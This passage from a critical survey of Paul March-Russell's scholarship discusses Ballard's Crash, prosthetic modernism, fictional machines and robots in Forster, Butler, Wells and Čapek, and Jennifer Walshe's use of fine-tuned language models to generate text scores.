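One can read "The Comet" as March-Russell reads Wells, as a story in which catastrophe promises renewal but fails to deliver it. However, Jim gains and loses the ordinary freedom to walk down a street, and "transcendence" seems too grand a word for that. Griffin's definition starts with people who have lost a shared order, so it is less useful for describing people whom that order had always excluded.

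March-Russell conceded something similar in 2024, when he wrote that, apart from the Argentinians Jorge Luis Borges and Adolfo Bioy Casares, his book had failed to deal with responses from the Global South. He blamed this partly on word limits and the focus of the series. As a possible starting point, he discussed Amos Tutuola's *My Life in the Bush of Ghosts* (1954), in which the Nigerian narrator meets a ghost with televisions for hands and through them sees and hears his mother and neighbours talking about him. Western reviewers admired Tutuola as a primitive, but March-Russell sees a man estranged both from his community's beliefs and from an imported technology. He proposes grouping West African writing of this sort with science fiction rather than "magical realism". The discussion is only a paragraph long, but it gives more weight to unequal economic development than to the search for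 transcendence, which makes it closer to his work on the postcolonial short story than to the 2015 book.

### Smaller pieces, 2017 to 2019

March-Russell published several shorter pieces between the book and these second thoughts. "Alien Pleasures: Modernism/Hybridity/Science Fiction" (March-Russell, 2017) appeared in a collection on popular modernism. His chapter for the *Cambridge History of Science Fiction* (2019) takes up the second of his original questions, what modernists took from science fiction. According to a University of Kent notice, he follows avant-garde artists from F. T. Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism, to the Soviet poet Vladimir Mayakovsky, across literature, cinema, painting and architecture. He argues that the avant-garde, modernism and science fiction became a repository for later artists. This adds something to the book's account of mutual exchange, because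 artists can keep drawing on the repository long after the people who created it have gone.

At the Modern Language Association's conference in Chicago, he tried the idea on two recent novels, Nicola Barker's *H(A)PPY* and Catherynne M. Valente's *Radiance*, discussing them in relation to "metamodernism", a term for contemporary writing that treats modernism as an era, a style or an archive. Later in 2019 he agreed to guest-edit a special issue of the online journal *Humanities* on modernism and science fiction. The suggested topics in the call for articles, in the University of Kent's *Paul March-Russell to act as guest editor for 'Humanities'* (2019), were science fiction elements in modernist writing and art, technology and the avant-garde, and cinema, with the emphasis again on what the modernists borrowed.

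### *Crash*

March-Russell's 2015 history ends, apart from its coda, with J. G. Ballard's *Crash*, and in 2024 he published a short book on the novel, *J. G. Ballard's Crash*. The novel's narrator, also named Ballard, becomes involved with a group of people who are sexually aroused by car crashes. March-Russell devotes chapters to the novel's critics, its writing, surrealism, bodies and pornography. The book is part of the Palgrave series Science Fiction and Fantasy: A New Canon, and he begins by asking what canon would include such a novel.

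March-Russell mainly argues that *Crash* is less a single novel than "an event composed of multiple iterations". Ballard first wrote "Crash!" as one of the fragmentary pieces in *The Atrocity Exhibition*. He then used it for an unperformed play, an exhibition of wrecked cars at the New Arts Laboratory in London and a short film, and he reworked the material again in *The Kindness of Women* (1991). March-Russell calls this a process rather than a product. His own research complicates this description, because it also shows that Ballard was short of money, badly wanted a bestseller, and cut the manuscript of the 1973 novel heavily with his editor, Tom Maschler, to widen its appeal.

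March-Russell connects *Crash* with Wyndham Lewis, the subject of an earlier chapter. He sets Ballard's "terminal irony" beside Lewis's "moronic inferno", a phrase for the decadence of the years between the wars. Since Jean Baudrillard's essay on the novel, critics have often read it instead as a postmodern work in which the difference between fiction and reality has disappeared. Adam Roberts, who reviewed March-Russell's book for Strange Horizons, thought the claim about Lewis was new and the study "persistently original". He wanted more on Alfred Jarry, whose mock science of "pataphysics" he considers a better guide to Ballard than surrealism.

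The chapter on sex is the most disputed. Critics have accused Ballard of a deep unease about women. March-Russell defends him with Angela Carter's idea of the "moral pornographer", an imagined artist who would use pornography to expose the real relations between men and women. Roberts detects "an element of wishful thinking" in this defence, because the sex in *Crash* is phallic and seen from a man's point of view. Carter's wording supports Roberts, since her pornographer accepts sexual licence "for all the genders" and Ballard's narrator hardly gives the women in the novel an equal share of it. The defence works better for the other half of Carter's idea, the demystification of the flesh, since few novelists have described bodies less romantically.

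Paul Kincaid liked the book's argument about pornography more than Roberts did. His review for the British Science Fiction Association, *J.G. Ballard's 'Crash' by Paul March-Russell*, calls it "an especially fruitful way into the grim mindscape of Crash". He noticed, however, that only one chapter in six deals with the New Wave, and that March-Russell gives more space to Lewis, Carter, pop artists and behaviourist psychologists than to science fiction. The question of the canon stays open, and Kincaid decided that it doesn't matter whether *Crash* is science fiction. Kincaid was a friendly reviewer who wrote another volume in the series, and both he and Roberts had contributed to *Foundation* under March-Russell. Still, he had noticed a real change in how March-Russell treated *Crash*, from the end of a history of science fiction in 2015 to a novel with the genre as one of its many influences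 in 2024.

Gwyneth Jones reviewed the book for *Foundation*. She was an apt choice because the book defends Ballard on feminist grounds. In the *Modernism/modernity* forum, Nick Hubble had traced a line of feminist science fiction from Woolf through Naomi Mitchison to Jones.

### Prosthetic modernism

March-Russell returned to bodies and machines in his next piece on the subject, the chapter "War, Wounds, and Waldos: Science Fiction and Prosthetic Modernism". It appeared in *The Edinburgh Companion to Science Fiction and the Medical Humanities* (2025), which Gavin Miller, Anna McFarlane and Donna McCormack edited. "Prosthetic Modernism" was already the title of a chapter in Tim Armstrong's *Modernism, Technology and the Body* (1998), a study that March-Russell credits with turning scholars of modernism towards technology. Armstrong distinguished prostheses that replace a missing part from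 those that extend what a healthy body can do. March-Russell's title covers both, since an artificial limb replaces one lost to a wound, while a waldo, a remote-controlled mechanical hand named after a 1942 story by Robert Heinlein, gives its user more reach and strength than the human body has.

*Modernism and Science Fiction* (2015) discusses mechanical women who came out of male fantasy and whose makers wanted something better than flesh. March-Russell's later work starts instead from the soldier who has lost an arm and wants to manage everyday tasks such as using a fork. Here people are joined to machines out of need, and the dream of transcendence comes later, if at all.

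## Robots, machine intelligence and AI-made music

In 2005, twenty years before his chapter on artificial limbs, March-Russell wrote about people's dependence on machines in a *Critical Survey* article on E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's characters live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, is content with this life. Her son Kuno wants to see her in person and finds a way up to the forbidden surface. When the Machine breaks down, they meet and die together.

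The article's title, which appears in the University of Kent's *Browse by Person* list, quotes the story's opening words, "Imagine, if you can", and gives the article's subjects as love, time and the impossibility of utopia, which suit the story. The Machine has abolished hunger and discomfort, but it can send Kuno only an image of his mother, so its utopia fails him long before the machinery breaks down. Forster also jokes about musical taste. The first fault Vashti notices is a gasping sigh in the Machine's symphonies. She complains, but nobody repairs it, and in time she hears it as part of the melody.

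*Robot Dreams* (March-Russell, 2017), a five-page piece for *Foundation*, reviews two London exhibitions, *Robots* at the Science Museum and a survey of the artist Eduardo Paolozzi at the Whitechapel Gallery. The first covered 500 years of attempts to build artificial people. *Much to learn about ourselves* (Devlin, 2017) picks out a clockwork monk and the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton from the eighteenth century that had a human player hidden inside. Paolozzi is best known to Londoners for the mosaics at Tottenham Court Road underground station, which *How Eduardo Paolozzi channelled the chaos of Modern life* (Martin, 2017) describes as a vast collage of images from technology, jazz and ethnography. The two shows pair well because the builders of automata wanted a machine to pass for a person, while Paolozzi, a friend of J. G. Ballard, made bronze figures whose skin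 carries the imprint of scrap machine parts.

### Husserl and the fear of machines

In *Machines Like Us*, March-Russell (2020) asked how modernist literature's technophobia, its fear of and hostility to machines, shaped writing about machine intelligence. The chapter appeared in *AI Narratives*, an Oxford University Press volume that grew out of workshops held by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It is the last chapter in the volume's first part, which begins with Homer. The Kent repository offers only an abstract, which sets out three steps and names the writers but gives almost none of the detailed readings.

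March-Russell begins with "Philosophy and the Crisis of European Man", a lecture that the German philosopher Edmund Husserl gave in 1935. Husserl thought that the natural sciences' success at measuring things had led Europeans to treat the mind as measurable too, and to lose sight of the experience from which all science starts. March-Russell finds in the lecture a tension between a vitalist idea of the human and the apparent sterility of machine technology. In his doctoral thesis, he had found a similar vitalism behind the late-Victorian taste for well-proportioned stories.

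Husserl is a slightly awkward choice for this role. He objected to a way of thinking rather than to engines, and he ended by calling for a "heroism of reason", which few vitalists would have done. He also spoke after all the chapter's main literary texts had appeared, so he cannot have influenced them. At most, he put into philosophical terms a worry that novelists had expressed for sixty years.

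March-Russell places him among writers closer to the subject. Gustave Le Bon, the French theorist of crowds, wrote in 1895 that a person in a crowd becomes an automaton. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that the modern city reduced its inhabitants to cogs. Walter Benjamin compared the jolts a pedestrian receives in traffic with the way a factory worker is drilled at a machine. All three feared that people were becoming mechanical, so the chapter's title can be read as a question about whether we have become like machines, as well as whether machines are like us. March-Russell also includes the illustrator Albert Robida, who drew comic pictures of an electrified twentieth century, and Émile Zola, whose locomotives and mines behave like animals.

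### Butler's machines and Wells's animals

The second step introduces two models of artificial life. The first is Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do it. Its author reasons that machines show little consciousness now, but so did the earliest animals, and machines are developing far faster. He replies to the objection that machines can't breed by saying that red clover can't either without bees, yet nobody denies that clover reproduces. In his view, people do for machines what bees do for clover, and already spend their lives feeding and tending them.

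Butler meant this to be funny, though he denied that he was mocking Darwin. He also included an opponent who argues that machines are simply limbs that people keep outside their bodies, as when a spade lengthens the forearm. The opponent loses the argument in *Erewhon*, but this view resembles what March-Russell later called prosthetic modernism.

The second model is H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896). Moreau cuts and grafts living animals into roughly human shape and teaches them to recite a Law against going on all fours, but they revert to being animals. March-Russell contrasts Butler's satire with this "grotesque rendering" and describes the Beast Folk as a form of cyborg life. A cyborg is usually part organism and part machine, and Moreau uses no machinery beyond his surgical instruments, so the word fits only if it covers any body that someone has redesigned for a purpose.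 With that allowance, the contrast is useful because Butler imagines machines acquiring the qualities of life, while Wells imagines someone manufacturing living creatures as if they were machines.

The last step covers Forster, Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, Raymond Roussel and Karel Čapek, who in March-Russell's account respond differently to Butler's and Wells's templates.

There is good evidence that Forster was responding to Butler and Wells. He later named *Erewhon* as an influence, and "The Machine Stops" reads as if Butler's treatise had come true, with the human race reduced to tending its Machine. He also said that the story was a reaction to one of Wells's heavens, so he had Wells's utopias in mind rather than *Moreau*. *Tomorrow's Eve*, in which an android is built to replace a singer, came out in 1886, ten years before *Moreau*, so Villiers can't have been responding to that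 novel. In his case, at least, "templates" has to mean types that a critic recognises afterwards. Roussel's *Impressions of Africa* (1910) presents both types as circus acts. An inventor shows a machine that paints landscapes by itself, and another performer has trained a worm to play the zither.

### The example of *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) shows how the two models can combine, although the details here come from the play, not from March-Russell's reading of it. Like Moreau, Old Rossum is a scientist who tries to make a man on a remote island. He uses a substance he has discovered that behaves like living matter. His successor, young Rossum, is an engineer who leaves out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as the ability to feel joy or play the violin. The result is the robot, which the company makes by the thousand and sells as cheap labour. *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*,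 an essay in the newsletter Everything Is Horrible, points out that the name comes from the Czech *robota*, or unpaid labour, and that these robots are flesh and blood, closer to clones than to metal men.

Čapek's robots therefore have the bodies of Wells's Beast Folk and do the work of Butler's machines. The plot is close to the Erewhonian prophecy. People stop working and then stop having children. One of the company's scientists secretly makes some robots more sensitive, and they lead a revolt that kills everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The robots don't know how to reproduce, so they seem likely to die out as well. Alquist then finds that two of them, Primus and Helena, are each willing to die for the other, and he sends them away as a new Adam and Eve.

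The ending is vitalist, since love distinguishes a living thing from an appliance. But Čapek gives love to robots made in a factory, which leaves little of the opposition between living humanity and sterile machinery. "Technophobia" also seems too narrow a word for the play. The robots do what their makers designed them to do until somebody changes the design, and Čapek is at least as hard on the directors who sell them and the governments that arm them. Everything Is Horrible notes that stories of robot rebellion have long expressed white anxieties about slave revolts. The chapter after March-Russell's in *AI Narratives* is about AI and slavery, so the editors evidently thought the subject needed separate treatment.

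### Jennifer Walshe's invented Ireland

March-Russell's fullest discussion of present-day AI is a 2023 essay for *Vector* on the Irish avant-garde composer Jennifer Walshe, whose work had recently been performed at the BBC Proms. In the Proms piece, Walshe sang and spoke about the race to Mars and digital immortality while the orchestra built a tower of bricks and wrapped a giraffe in crinkly paper. The essay is mainly about two longer projects, an invented history of Irish experimental music and a collection of scores for training AI.

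The invented history is an online archive called Aisteach, an Irish word for "strange" that can also mean "wonderful" or "droll". It developed from an earlier project in which Walshe presented the work of nine artists, all of them Walshe under other names. She had searched reference works and archives for an Irish musical avant-garde and found none. She told the composer Rob Casey that some of what was missing had never existed, "because there was never space for it to exist". So she and her collaborators invented an avant-garde, with biographies, photographs, documents and recordings. The artists include the Guinness Dadaists, three brewery workers of the early 1920s. The real Guinness brewery was a progressive employer at the time, and its workers had decent wages and some leisure. The website has a notice saying that all the artists are fictitious.

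March-Russell argues that this care over wages and working hours distinguishes Aisteach from a prank. Visitors who see that three brewery workers could have made sound poetry may wonder what is stopping them from making their own. He compares Walshe with the critic Mark Fisher, who wrote about the futures that popular culture promised and then dropped. In March-Russell's view, Fisher's lost futures return only as ghosts, whereas Walshe wants to use hers. But he notices a romantic streak in her fondness for outsiders, which is in tension with her dislike of sentimental Irish myth-making.

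### The dataset and the exchange with the machine

The second project is *The Text Score Dataset 1.0* (2021). A text score is a piece of music written as verbal instructions instead of notes. RNCM's *AI Text Scores* (2021) is an interview for the Royal Northern College of Music in which Walshe gave the example of an Annea Lockwood piece that tells the performer to set fire to a piano. Walshe likes the form because anyone who can read can use it. March-Russell puts the collection at over 3,000 scores, while the college puts it at over 3,500. Ragnar Árni Ólafsson, a fellow musician, typed up many of them by hand, and the work took four years.

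David De Roure, a professor at Oxford, then adapted AI models to the collection. He began with a network that learns to predict each character from the ones before it. Because it works letter by letter, it can learn the layout of a score and invent words. He also took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a large body of web text, and trained it further on the scores. The musicians varied settings such as the "temperature", which controls how often a model's output departs from the most likely option. Walshe told the RNCM interviewer that researchers usually want a reliable system, but "we want unreliability". While Forster's Vashti learns to put up with the machine's faults, Walshe was looking for odd juxtapositions that she could use in performance.

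March-Russell is most interested in how Walshe works back and forth with a model. She gave her notebooks to a machine learning project run by Bob Sturm and Oded Ben-Tal and received a text that March-Russell says could pass for gobbledygook or Dada, depending on the reader. She treated it as a document from the future and tried to work out what piece it might be the plan for. She learned it, performed it, and fed the recording back in. March-Russell says this could in theory go on for ever, with the machine learning and Walshe understanding more at each exchange. But a model learns from a new recording only if someone trains it again with the recording included. If it merely processes the recording and returns a result, the exchange changes Walshe's understanding but not the model.

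### Biased data and clichés

March-Russell uses Walshe's criticism of *Sunspring* (2016), a short science fiction film with an AI-written script, to explain why the choice of data matters. Walshe said that the training scripts came from run-of-the-mill Hollywood films, mostly written and directed by men. March-Russell concludes that the AI therefore repeated the biases in its data, producing male tropes and dramatic clichés. In his account, Walshe wants instead to move the dominant male voices aside and bring female, queer and working-class ones to the centre.

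The argument conflates two problems. A model trained only on Hollywood scripts will certainly write like them, and different training data will change its style. But cliché also comes from the method, because a program that keeps choosing likely continuations will tend towards the familiar whoever wrote its examples. If it is trained only on radical women composers, it will produce their clichés. Walshe's other techniques, raising the temperature and working through many versions, address this better than changing the data does. March-Russell himself says that her album *A Late Anthology of Early Music* (2020) went through forty versions, which he thinks makes it more than nonsense.

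Training a model like GPT-2 on 3,500 short texts also has a limited effect. The model learns the style of a text score but keeps much of what it learned from the web. Walshe acknowledged the collection's bias in the accompanying booklet, writing that it depended on "what's easily accessible", and so it is mostly European in outlook. She asked readers to send in their own scores, and March-Russell treats this bias as a reason to make the next version.

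### Training on a history that never happened

As far as March-Russell knew, Walshe had not combined the two projects, and he proposes that she should. The scores and texts of the imaginary Irish avant-garde could go into the next dataset alongside real ones, and the models would then produce new music derived partly from the work of invented artists. He connects this with "hyperstition", a term for fictions that help make themselves true. The term is associated with accelerationism, the view that technological change should be pushed faster, but he says that Walshe is not an accelerationist, because the future frightens her as much as it excites her.

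The idea is attractive and easy to try, but it would probably do less for neglected voices than March-Russell hopes. The Guinness Dadaists stand for people who were shut out of art, but Walshe and her collaborators wrote their works, so adding them to the data would mostly add more Walshe. The archive's honesty also depends on the notice telling visitors that it is fiction, and people listening to the output of a model trained on the scores would not see that notice. This hardly matters in a concert, but it would matter if the results began to circulate as evidence about Irish music. In his 2020 *Foundation* editorial, March-Russell had told readers to go back to the archives and see who was really there. Here he wants to improve on an archive of invented artists, which is reasonable for artists but risky for historians.

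The essay also quotes Walshe's forecast, from a 2018 talk, that "within 15 to 40 years" machines would write music in many genres that nobody could tell from human work. She expected many musicians to lose their jobs, and feared that global corporations would control the technology. March-Russell does not dispute the forecast. Her dates now look too cautious, since the earliest is 2033 and AI-made songs in popular styles can already pass for human work. These songs have little to do with Walshe's own music, which is clearly unconventional.

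March-Russell detects "something of the tech-utopian" in Walshe but balances it with her warnings. He repeats her point that everyone's online behaviour supplies training data, adds that we are all composing the future through it, and asks whether it is the future we want. The metaphor overstates people's control, because a composer decides what to write and most people have no say in what a company does with their clicks.

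### Clarke's computers and the "tech bros"

The Walshe essay seems to be March-Russell's only extended discussion of machine learning. Two later conversations touch on related subjects, but not on generative AI. The first is Sylvia Bishop's interview *The Best Books by Arthur C. Clarke* (2024), for the website Five Books. March-Russell left *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features the murderous computer HAL 9000, off his list because he thinks scholars' attention to it and two other novels has distorted the general view of Clarke.

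The computers March-Russell does discuss are harmless in themselves. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a "benevolent, benign central computer" runs the city of Diaspar, and March-Russell links it to the new science of cybernetics and the early books of Norbert Wiener. Diaspar's problem is that nobody has any work to do, and the hero is bored. In "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), Tibetan monks use a computer to finish a list of divine names that would have taken them 15,000 years by hand. The machine works perfectly, and the stars go out once the list is complete. March-Russell describes Clarke's scientists as the reverse of Frankenstein, but notes that they like to keep their plans secret from elected governments.

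He was much less indulgent about that habit in Strange Horizons' 2025 podcast *Critical Friends Episode 17*. He said that science fiction from Wells to Kim Stanley Robinson has kept suggesting that a self-appointed scientific elite will put the world right. He thought that "tech bros" had grown up on this idea, and told listeners to look at the mess they were making. He preferred the slow reforms in E. J. Swift's *When There Are Wolves Again*, where parliaments and laws still work if people push them. His fellow guest, the Zimbabwean critic Jacqueline Nyathi, disagreed. She said that people with money and power don't follow those rules, and that systems that caused a problem can't be expected to solve it. March-Russell called her answer inspiring and said he would have to think it through.
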